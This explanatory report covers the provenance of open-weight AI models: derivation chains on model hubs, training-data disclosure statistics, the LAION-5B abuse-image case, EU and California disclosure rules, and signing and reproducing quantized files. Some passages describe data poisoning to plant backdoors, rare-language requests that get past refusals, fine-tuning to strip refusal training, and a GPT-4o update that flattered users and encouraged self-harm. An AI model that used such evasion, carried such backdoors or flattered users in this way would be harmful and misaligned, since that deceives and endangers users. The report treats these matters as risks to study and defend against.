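# Provenance and trust in AI models built on unvetted training data

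## How applications come to depend on a base model and its training data

A base model is an AI model that a developer trains from scratch on a large body of data and that others then build on. Few firms that sell or use AI applications train their own. A retailer's website chatbot or a hospital's letter-sorting tool usually runs on another company's model, which the firm either rents over the internet or downloads and runs on its own machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the learned numbers, also called parameters, that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Publishing the weights does not oblige the developer to disclose anything about the training data, and many developers say little about it.

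This division of labour makes AI cheap to apply, but it also makes an application depend on decisions its owner did not make: which websites a developer copied, what it filtered out, what it taught the model to refuse, and what others later changed. Whether a deployer (the organisation that puts a model into use) can rely on the application depends partly on how much of that history anyone can reconstruct.

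### From collected data to a finished application

A developer first gathers material from web crawls, public datasets, licensed archives, the logs of its own products, paid writers and the output of other models. It then removes duplicates, filters out pages it considers worthless or dangerous, and cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that if a supplier changes its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service changes how it removes duplicates, the change enters the dataset unnoticed unless someone recorded the state of the source at the time. Large datasets are also hard to inspect. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion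 samples behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that nobody could then list all the image generators that descended from it.

Pretraining turns the data into a base model. For a language model, the developer's software runs through trillions of tokens, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch to reduce the error. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Nobody can identify this knowledge by inspecting the weights, either. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained weights from scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a person can work out by inspection.

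Most developers then post-train the base model, which means training it further on examples of instructions and good answers, and on human or automated judgements of which of two answers is better. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests.

Once the weights are public, a modifier (a person or firm that alters someone else's model) can make a derived model in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as ten thousand past customer enquiries with good replies. If the added dataset is large and general, practitioners call this continued pretraining. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, which is expensive. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning keeps the original weights *W* unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In LoRA, a common method, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices,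 *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536. An adapter works as intended only on the base model it was trained for, but Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no software tracks or enforces the match.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so a merged model has several parents. The simplest method takes a weighted average of their parameters, which for two models is α*θ*₁ + (1 − α)*θ*₂. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and the rounding alters the model slightly. A model of seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Some modifiers only convert a model to another file format and upload it again.

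In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. The student can learn much of the teacher's behaviour while its file shows no obvious trace of the teacher.

Developers and modifiers publish their work on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family relations among 1.86 million of the hub's models. One of the smaller family trees starts from a version of Granite, a language model by IBM. Eighteen models were derived directly from it, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had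 derivatives of their own, but the tree still came to 146 derivatives over five generations. The deployer picks a model at the end of such a branch, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to the deployer's own documents and software, and opens it to users.

### Three questions inside the word "provenance"

People use "provenance" for at least three things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

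Data provenance is the record of what a model was trained on, where that material came from and how the developer filtered it. It matters to a firm that worries about copyright, personal information, or bias and falsehoods in the sources. Model lineage is the record of which earlier models a model descends from, whether through their weights or, as in distillation, through their outputs. A firm needs it to find out whether a fault reported in one model may also exist in its own. File integrity means that a model file is exactly the one its named maker released. It matters if someone may have swapped or altered the file before the firm received it.

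File integrity is by far the easiest of the three to check. The maker publishes a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and the firm compares it with the hash of its own copy. But Cesarano and Monperrus argue that hash verification cannot show that a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) came from the documented training procedure, because nobody can repeat a large training run and get exactly the same weights. A file with a matching hash can also be harmful. They note that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them.

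In practice, a model can easily have some of the three properties without the others. A firm that downloads an open-weight model from a large developer's official account may have perfect file integrity and a clear lineage but still know almost nothing about the training data. If a stranger uploads a supposed copy of a model whose training data is fully public, the data is well documented, but the file may not be that model. Quantizing a model also changes the file's hash, so users can no longer check it against the original developer's hash, and "the named maker" is now whoever did the quantizing.

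### Safety checks that travel and safety checks that stay behind

Developers of the most capable models rarely rely on a single safeguard. Some safeguards work by changing the weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. Others run outside the model on the provider's servers, so people who download the model don't get them.

If the developer filters instructions for making pathogens out of the training data, every later copy of the model starts without them. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering considerably reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but they also cite Wallace and colleagues (2025), who found that one filtering method did little when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering out a whole scientific domain seems to work better than filtering for something like toxicity.

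Models built on a base model can also inherit its refusal training, but this is easier to lose. A modifier can remove it deliberately, and according to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned for that purpose. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring back harmful behaviour, which is more troubling for an ordinary firm. A modifier who only wanted a politer assistant may have weakened the refusals without noticing. How often other faults survive modification is a separate question that requires experiments.

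The checks that stay with the provider include filters on what users type and what the model returns, identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse, enforcement of usage rules, and the power to withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues illustrate the power to withdraw with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, which had over three million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could have stopped distributing the model, but existing copies would have kept working.

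The provider of a hosted model can withdraw a bad version, but it can also change a good one without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus report that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months on one widely cited benchmark, and that customers had neither a public list of changes nor a way to select the older version. A downloaded model does not change in this way, and the firm that runs it can add its own filters and monitoring, but the firm has to know that the model comes without them.

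### A customer-service assistant, link by link

Consider a mid-sized firm that sells household appliances and wants an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and repairs. It does not want customer data to leave its own servers, so it looks on a hub for a model that will run on one modest machine. It finds a 4-bit copy of a model that someone has fine-tuned for customer service. The copy comes from a community account that specialises in quantizing other people's models. The fine-tune is the work of a small company, which started from the post-trained release of a large developer. The firm's model thus sits two derivations below the developer's release. (The case is invented, but each link in it is common.)

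| Link | Who acts | What that party knows | What the firm can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Large developer and its suppliers | Sources and filters, though not every item in the data | Whatever the developer's technical report contains, often little beyond total size |
| Pretraining | Large developer | The training recipe, the computing power, abandoned attempts | The architecture and a general account of the method |
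| Post-training | Large developer | What it trained the model to refuse, and its own test results | Published test results for the original release |
| Fine-tuning | Small company | Its own tuning data; about the base model, only what the developer published | A model card (the description on the model's page), if the company wrote one |
| Quantization | Community account | The software and settings; perhaps nothing about the tuning data | The file format, the number of bits, a link to the parent model |
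| Hub | Hosting website | Accounts, upload dates, file hashes, download counts | The same page as any visitor, and the hash |
| Application | The firm | Its instructions, its documents, its customers' conversations | Everything that the assistant says in use |

No one in this chain has the full record. The small company cannot pass on information it never had about the pretraining data, and the quantizer knows even less. The uploader names the parent model in a field, which they can leave empty or fill in incorrectly. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these declarations.

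The large developer, in turn, does not know that the appliance firm exists. If it later discovers a serious fault in its model, it can publish a notice, but it has no list of people to warn, and the firm will realise that the notice applies to it only if it knows which models its own derives from. The published test results describe the original release at full precision, before the fine-tuning and the rounding, and perhaps nobody has run those tests on the file the firm uses.

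One advantage for the firm is that it has the full weights, so it can examine the finished model for as long as it likes and test it with its own customers' questions. If it had rented a closed model instead, it would know no more about the training data and could not inspect the weights, but the provider's filters and monitoring would still be in place.

### How common such chains are

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest measurement. Several team members work at Hugging Face, and the team had access to the hub's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million then on the hub, accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads.

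Hub records often lack details such as training data or ancestry, so paid annotators collected these by reading the documentation of a smaller sample of models. The team sampled the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the 53,000 places went to only 2,875 different models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) gives the same share for the hub's top 200 models, which may be a misstatement of this result.)

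Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data was both disclosed and publicly available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025. Over the same years, the share going to models with no information about their training data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Models two or more derivations removed from a base model received 7% of downloads. That figure covers only the popular models in the hand-labelled sample, and long chains may be more or less common among the hundreds of thousands of obscure ones.

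The fall in data availability is much more certain than its size, because the annotators considered only the data that a derived model's maker had added in the last step. A quantized copy of a fully documented model therefore counts as "not disclosed" if its maker mentions no new data. Quantized models grew from nothing to 12.2% of downloads over the period, so they could explain at most about 12 of the 33 points by which the undisclosed share rose. Plain repackaging may explain a few more. Conversely, a fine-tune on a public dataset counts as fully available even if its base model's data is secret. The share of downloads whose whole ancestry is open to inspection could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

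Longpre and colleagues also describe a layer of intermediaries that hardly existed a few years ago. In the year to August 2025, three organisations that mainly repackage and quantize other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that lists 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with some 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. The report, which Fortune (2026) dates to 14 August, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Alibaba itself counts over 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice as many, presumably because it uses a different counting method.

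Download counts are good for showing trends and rough proportions, but they are at best a proxy for use. Hugging Face registers a download for any web request to a model's storage, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, and much of that traffic comes from machines. One popular piece of serving software, for example, fetches a small, old Meta model every time its developers run their automated tests. Longpre and colleagues tried to remove such noise in some of their analyses by counting a download only if the model was less than a year old. Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between a model's monthly downloads and the number of users who had liked it. Download counts also don't distinguish a hobbyist who tries a model once from a company that downloads it once and serves it to a million customers.

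### How much developers disclose

Every later party in the chain depends on what the original developer publishes. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the most opaque topics. One indicator covers whether the developer discloses the models from which its own model derives, including any teacher used in distillation. Six of the thirteen companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points in the group of indicators that includes this one, according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

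The average scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored low: Alibaba got 26, DeepSeek 32, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average is about 49, which removes roughly half of the drop. Of the companies the team approached, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Still, seven of the nine companies that the Index scored in both years went down, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, and in some cases companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. Some of the decline is therefore real, but nobody can say exactly how much.

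No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by October of that year, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented the 2025 scores as current. The closest thing to an update is Ul Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which applied the 24 indicators that concern pretraining to 41 individual releases, with a cut-off in late August 2026. A language model scored the releases first, and both authors then checked every entry, although the second check was not independent of the first. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 of the 24 requirements. Developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of them, adequately described how they had acquired it for five, named the main public datasets for one, and gave a breakdown by subject for none. The 14 releases whose developers also published code and data, or enough detail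 to reproduce the training, averaged 16.07. Part of that gap results from how the authors grouped the releases.

Fully documented models exist, but they seldom attract attention. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source AI. The Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source.

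Newer releases are not reliably better documented. Ul Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases within model families and found that the score fell in eleven, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its last four entries. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources by name with the proportion of each, but no later Llama report in the study did. A firm that relies on an older report to understand a newer model is therefore guessing, unless the developer has said the earlier details still apply.

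Derived models tend to be documented even less thoroughly than the models they are built on. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards get shorter from parent model to derived model and contain more template and machine-written text. About a third of the models on the hub had no card. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates 39 models on documentation criteria from the European Union's AI Act. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, a fine-tune of another company's model, scored lowest.

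## The case for making developers disclose their training data

Researchers, rights holders and open-source groups who want developers to disclose their training data argue that outsiders need to see the data to find faults in it. They also doubt that developers will look for faults themselves. In 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the forensic researcher Bryce Westlake suggests that companies ignore illegal material in their data because they have no solution for it, and because anyone who drew attention to it would have to act. Rights holders have a more direct interest, since they can hardly enforce their rights against copying they don't know about. Open Future (2024) argues that others may also have legitimate reasons to know what a model was trained on.

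### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

The best evidence for this view is LAION-5B, the image dataset in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in 2023. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it from a public crawl of the web. Each of its roughly 5.85 billion entries consists of a link to an image, its caption and a few computed values, such as the estimated probability that the image is unsafe. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so developers download them from the links for training. When LAION announced the dataset, one of its arguments for openness was that dangers might otherwise go unnoticed.

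David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, began the search in September 2023 after an outside tip. American law forbids most researchers to view such images, so he needed a method that didn't require anyone at Stanford to open them. He combined several techniques in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) and explained them to Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

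Thiel started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each image, computes a perceptual hash (a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes the picture) and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then used the dataset's embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images close together, to find the images closest to the confirmed ones, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. To find abuse images not yet on any list, he ran a classifier built by the child-safety organisation Thorn and passed the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. He also compared the exact file hashes in the dataset with a list from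 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

The search produced 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. Thiel considered this an undercount, partly because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead. He guessed that the true number was two to five times higher. The search relied on LAION's links, ratings, embeddings and hashes, which he would not have had for a closed dataset. He told Hendrix he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could not check them.

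Disclosure made it possible to search the dataset for illegal images, but someone still needed the means and motivation to do it, and the discovery was slow. LAION's lead engineer had acknowledged in 2021 that the filters might have missed illegal images. In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, and one of the dataset's engineers responded seven months later. The systematic search came only in late 2023, from a researcher who had access to hash lists and partners who could legally verify the matches.

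### What happened to the dataset and to the models

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, after comparing the entries with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). Deleting only those links would have let anyone compare the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images, a danger Thiel had pointed out to Hendrix. LAION therefore also deleted many other suspect entries, 65 million in one version and 176 million in a stricter one. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remain.

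LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. The figure supports Stanford's order of magnitude for known images. But it cannot be an upper bound on all abuse images in the dataset, because LAION looked only for exact hash matches with lists of already reported images, a method that misses resized copies and images nobody had reported.

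The models were much harder to fix than the dataset. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and he recommended withdrawing those without added safety measures. Runway, which released version 1.5, left it on Hugging Face until the end of August 2024. It removed the model days after a Berkeley researcher asked about it, and called this a planned retirement of unmaintained models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Other people had copies, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* page, which belongs to a different account, still offered the model in August 2026 and named a LAION dataset as its training data. A case study on Thorn's work from Partnership on AI (2024) describes derivatives of version 1.5 as still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web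 communities.

Nobody has established how much the abuse images in the data contributed to this. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, they probably had some influence, but a model can also produce such images by combining what it learned about adult sexual content with what it learned about children. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B's development, replied that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and that Runway had released version 1.5. A fault in a dataset is therefore a good reason to examine the models trained on it, but does not show what any one of them learned.

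### The EU summary, field by field

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a common minimal baseline. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains the template's three parts.

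In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, lists the kinds of data (text, images, audio, video) and estimates how much of each it used. For text, the provider picks one of only three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A model trained on 12 trillion tokens is in the same range as one trained on 40 trillion.

The second part, on sources, has different requirements for each kind of data:

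- Public datasets: the provider names each large one and may describe the smaller ones together.
- Licensed and other private data: the provider states whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders, but not with whom. It describes private datasets from other suppliers in general terms if their names are not publicly known.
- Scraped data: the provider describes its crawlers and the collection period, and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by volume. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.
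- User data: the provider discloses whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, such as email.
- Synthetic data: the provider discloses whether it trained on the output of other models, and identifies those models.

In the third part, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining under EU copyright law and how it removed illegal content.

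The template lets providers withhold individual works and pages, the names of licensors, the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and the details of their filters. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* notes that the Commission made allowances for trade secrets and confidential business information. Many rights holders will learn little from the list of domains. A photographer whose pictures are on a large platform will see only the platform's name, and her own small website will probably fall outside the top 10%.

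LAION-5B is a useful test of the template. Thiel found abuse images on large, ordinary platforms, including Reddit and Twitter, so a list of domains would not have revealed a problem. The dataset's name would have been very useful, because anyone could have searched LAION-5B itself. The summary is thus most informative about data that is already public. If a developer scrapes its own data and keeps it private, outsiders get a description but nothing they can search.

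The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, but the office will not audit the content itself.

### California's law and the AI bill of materials

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, if the developer makes them available to Californians. The statute lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough) and their types, how the data serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned it,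 when it was collected and when the developer first used it.

AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose whether their data contains copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, whether it includes personal or aggregate consumer information, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data. The EU template has no direct questions about copyrighted or personal content. But AB 2013 does not require a list of scraped domains, and developers can answer several of its items with a yes or no.

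An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The idea comes from the software industry, where firms use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. The two main formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. SPDX added separate profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, in 2024. The model profile has fields for the type of model, its training, its limitations and its energy use, and the dataset profile covers size, collection method, known biases and sensitive personal information. A relationship called "trainedOn" can link a model to its training dataset. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023. It stores a model card with the model's task, architecture, datasets and test results, and its "pedigree" field can record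 the model's ancestors.

Both formats can handle far more detail than either law requires, but most of the fields are optional, and a file with nearly all of them empty can still be valid. An empty field can also mean several things, a weakness that the Apache Software Foundation's Sourcelume project tries to fix. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a training record that refers to each dataset by a permanent identifier, with its token count and share of the total. The developer must declare the disclosure "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". Sourcelume gives each claim a standard form and a stable address so that other people can check it, but does not check whether the claim is true.

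### What the deployer of a derived model would learn

The appliance firm from the earlier example uses a quantized copy of a small company's fine-tune of a large developer's model. Suppose researchers find a serious fault in a public dataset, and the firm wants to know whether its assistant descends from a model trained on that dataset.

| What the firm wants to know | EU training-data summary | AB 2013 | AI bill of materials |
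|---|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets are in the base model | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners, in summary | Name, version and hash of each, if the author entered them |
| What the fine-tuner added | The added data only, and only after a significant modification | A summary, if the change was material and the product is public | A separate dataset entry, if the author made one |
| Which model is the parent | Name of the original model and a link to its summary, where one exists | No specific field | A field for ancestors |
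| Whether a program can search it | No, it is a document for readers | No, it is a web page | Yes |

To use the EU summary, the firm would have to trace its copy back to the large developer and read that developer's document. The small company's own summary, if it had to write one, would cover only the data it had added, and the quantizer did no training, so it has no data to report. If the record of one step is missing, the firm may therefore be unable to learn about any of the earlier training data. AB 2013 probably has a similar limit, because it refers to data "used by the developer", which a fine-tuner can read as its own data.

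If the firm had a complete set of bills of materials, it could search all its products for the dataset's identifier within minutes. But each party in the supply chain would have to pass on its supplier's record and add its own, and neither format requires this.

### Developers who publish the data itself

A few developers publish more than summaries of their training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model fully transparent if its developer has published the weights, the training code, and all or most of the training data. It lists thirteen examples, including OLMo, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Apertus was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, mostly from web documents in over a thousand languages. Its developers filtered out personal information and excluded pages whose owners had opted out of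 crawling.

For some questions, access to the data is clearly better than any description of it. A deployer who doubts a model's test scores, for example, can check whether the test questions were in the training data. But three of the thirteen on the list have parts missing, such as data that Nvidia had no right to redistribute with Nemotron 3. Some developers publish links instead of texts, and linked pages can change or vanish, as many of LAION's did. Part of the training data may also be the output of another model whose own data is secret. Zingg and colleagues give the example of Apertus, whose developers used answers written by one model and partly scored by another in the alignment stage.

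Open-source groups have argued for years over whether to require developers to release their training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, completed in late 2024, accepts detailed documentation where the developer cannot share the data. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation defends this compromise in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, arguing that developers often have no right to share their data, so requiring them to do so would in effect prevent open distribution. Critics answer that training data is the AI equivalent of source code, and that a model without it is not open source.

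The G7's digital ministers approved a text defining four tiers of AI openness in Paris on 29 May 2026 and published it in June. Staff of the Open Source Initiative helped to draft it. The highest tier, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the full training data as well as the weights and code. The second, "Open Source AI", is stricter than the Initiative's own definition, according to a forum summary by jomaris, because a developer may withhold data only if publishing it is legally or technically impossible. The third, "Open Weights", covers models under an open-source licence, and the fourth, "Weights Available", covers models under a more restrictive one.

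The text creates no duty to disclose. Its practical effect is to make it harder for a developer to call a model open while revealing nothing about its data. TechTarget cites a May 2026 survey in which the analyst Stephen O'Grady found that none of 40 models with available weights qualified for the two highest tiers. He must have left out models such as OLMo or applied stricter criteria than Zingg and colleagues, but his result agrees with the broader evidence that qualifying models are rare.

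### Objections from developers and security researchers

Developers compete partly on which data they collect and how they mix it, and they regard this as a trade secret. xAI sued California at the end of 2025, claiming that AB 2013 would force it to reveal valuable secrets. Supporters of disclosure reply that a list of sources is not enough to reproduce the mix. The EU template does not require proportions or filter settings, and Meta published both the sources and the proportions for its first Llama model. This reply is good where a law requires only a summary, but weaker against a demand for the data itself. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improves models, and its owners are unlikely to let a developer publish it.

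The legal risk is more serious. Anyone can search an open dataset for their own book or address and take the result to court, whereas it is harder to prove what a closed model was trained on. Zingg and colleagues report that this legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data. Rights holders would answer that a developer's wish to avoid lawsuits is no reason to hide the evidence. Both points are valid, and together they make a fairly strong case for requiring all developers to disclose. As long as disclosure is voluntary, developers who disclose face lawsuits that their more secretive competitors avoid. A rule for everyone would reduce this disadvantage, although it would not settle whether the copying was lawful.

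Zingg and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that published data does much less for security than published source code. Programmers can review code, but nobody can read trillions of tokens, and automated tools cannot yet examine them in enough depth. An attacker may need only a few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These documents can be disguised, and in theory some backdoors are undetectable even to someone with full access to the model. Users also have to trust that the developer trained the model on the published data, which requires a different kind of evidence.

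The LAION case suggests that this objection is right about some faults and wrong about others. Thiel was able to search 5.85 billion entries without reading them all because he had examples of what he was looking for. Copyrighted books, test questions and personal details can be found in the same way. A deliberately hidden backdoor is different, because nobody knows in advance what it looks like. Disclosure therefore protects well against carelessness but does little to prevent sabotage. Zingg and colleagues concentrate on security, so they give sabotage more weight than a firm mainly worried about copyright or privacy would.

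They also warn that openness can help attackers. If the data is public, attackers can see which languages are rare in it and write harmful requests in those languages, which often gets past a model's refusals. If they know how the developer filters its data, they can design poisoned documents that pass the filter. And if a dataset consists of links, they can replace what the links lead to. LAION partly addressed this last problem in 2023 by computing hashes of its images, so a developer who downloads the images later can reject any that have changed.

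These risks are real, but most of them seem modest for a model whose weights are already public. Zingg and colleagues say open weights help attackers most, because attackers can use them to remove a model's refusals cheaply. Access to the training data helps these attackers somewhat more, but withholding it would not take away what they already have. Their strongest point is that faults are harder to fix in a language model than in ordinary software. A software company can usually correct a few lines of code and send out an update, but quick repairs to a language model are unreliable, full retraining is expensive, and there is no established way to update copies that people have downloaded. Zingg and colleagues therefore don't recommend full openness in every case, and suggest that open weights and code with closed data may sometimes suit a user better.

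A developer could also show its data to selected auditors under a confidentiality agreement. That would protect trade secrets and avoid publishing a directory of illegal images, but far fewer people would look at the data. Thiel knows the dangers of open datasets well, but he still told Hendrix that the data behind closed models should be publicly auditable.

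## The case for requiring proof of how a model was made

A published dataset is useful evidence about a model only if the developer trained the model on it, and outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for that. Many cryptographers and security researchers think a statement about training is worth little unless outsiders can check it, because a dishonest developer can publish the same statement as an honest one.

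Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) extend the argument to governments in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Laws such as the EU's AI Act impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training computation, but regulators rely on those developers to report the amount. A treaty between rival states could hardly rely on self-reporting. Nuclear inspectors visit sites and take samples, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system.

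The available methods range from signing the finished file to replaying the entire training run. The stronger methods require far more computation, and so far they work only on fairly small models.

### Signatures, and the copy that people run

A file's origin is the easiest thing to prove. The developer computes the hash of every file in a release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the manifest and that their copies of the files match it. A bare hash on a download page gives less protection, because an intruder who takes over the page can replace both the file and the hash. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, and Nvidia's model catalogue both support signed manifests. Sigstore also has a transparency log, a public register that lets people add entries but not delete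 them, so nobody can quietly withdraw a signature.

A valid signature proves who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the model was trained. Many users also never run the file that the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines this problem for GGUF, a popular file format for running quantized models on ordinary computers. The developer signs the full-precision weights, but quantization changes the hash, so the signature doesn't match the quantized copy, whether or not the quantizer planted a backdoor. The quantizer can sign the copy too, but that signature would be valid even if the copy contained a backdoor.

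To connect the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes. Open-source programmers already run this kind of check on ordinary software. In continuous tests of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, over 96% of packages come out identical when a second machine builds them from source code.

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai checked whether each of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face recorded enough information to repeat the quantization. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough.

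The count of zero passing repositories makes the problem look worse than it is. GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings of the machine that did the quantizing, so a repository could pass only if its model card supplied these details, and no card did. Nineteen cards named the version of llama.cpp, the program most people use for quantizing. The main inputs, full-precision weights and calibration data, were easier to find. An outsider could obtain both for between 111 and 148 of the repositories, depending on how strictly one counts.

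Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. They then supplied two details that the cards omitted. One was the exact number format of each group of weights, which a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't specify but anyone can read from the published file. The other was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. With both details right, they reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 processor, the usual kind in a PC. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it. Someone willing to guess the missing settings can therefore reproduce at least three of the 198 files in the census, and perhaps many more.

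People who quantize models often use an importance matrix, a set of statistics about which weights matter most, which they obtain by running the model over sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one such matrix from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and a file quantized with the new matrix differed in 141 of its 335 groups of weights. Anyone who quantizes a model this way and wants others to check the work must therefore publish the matrix itself.

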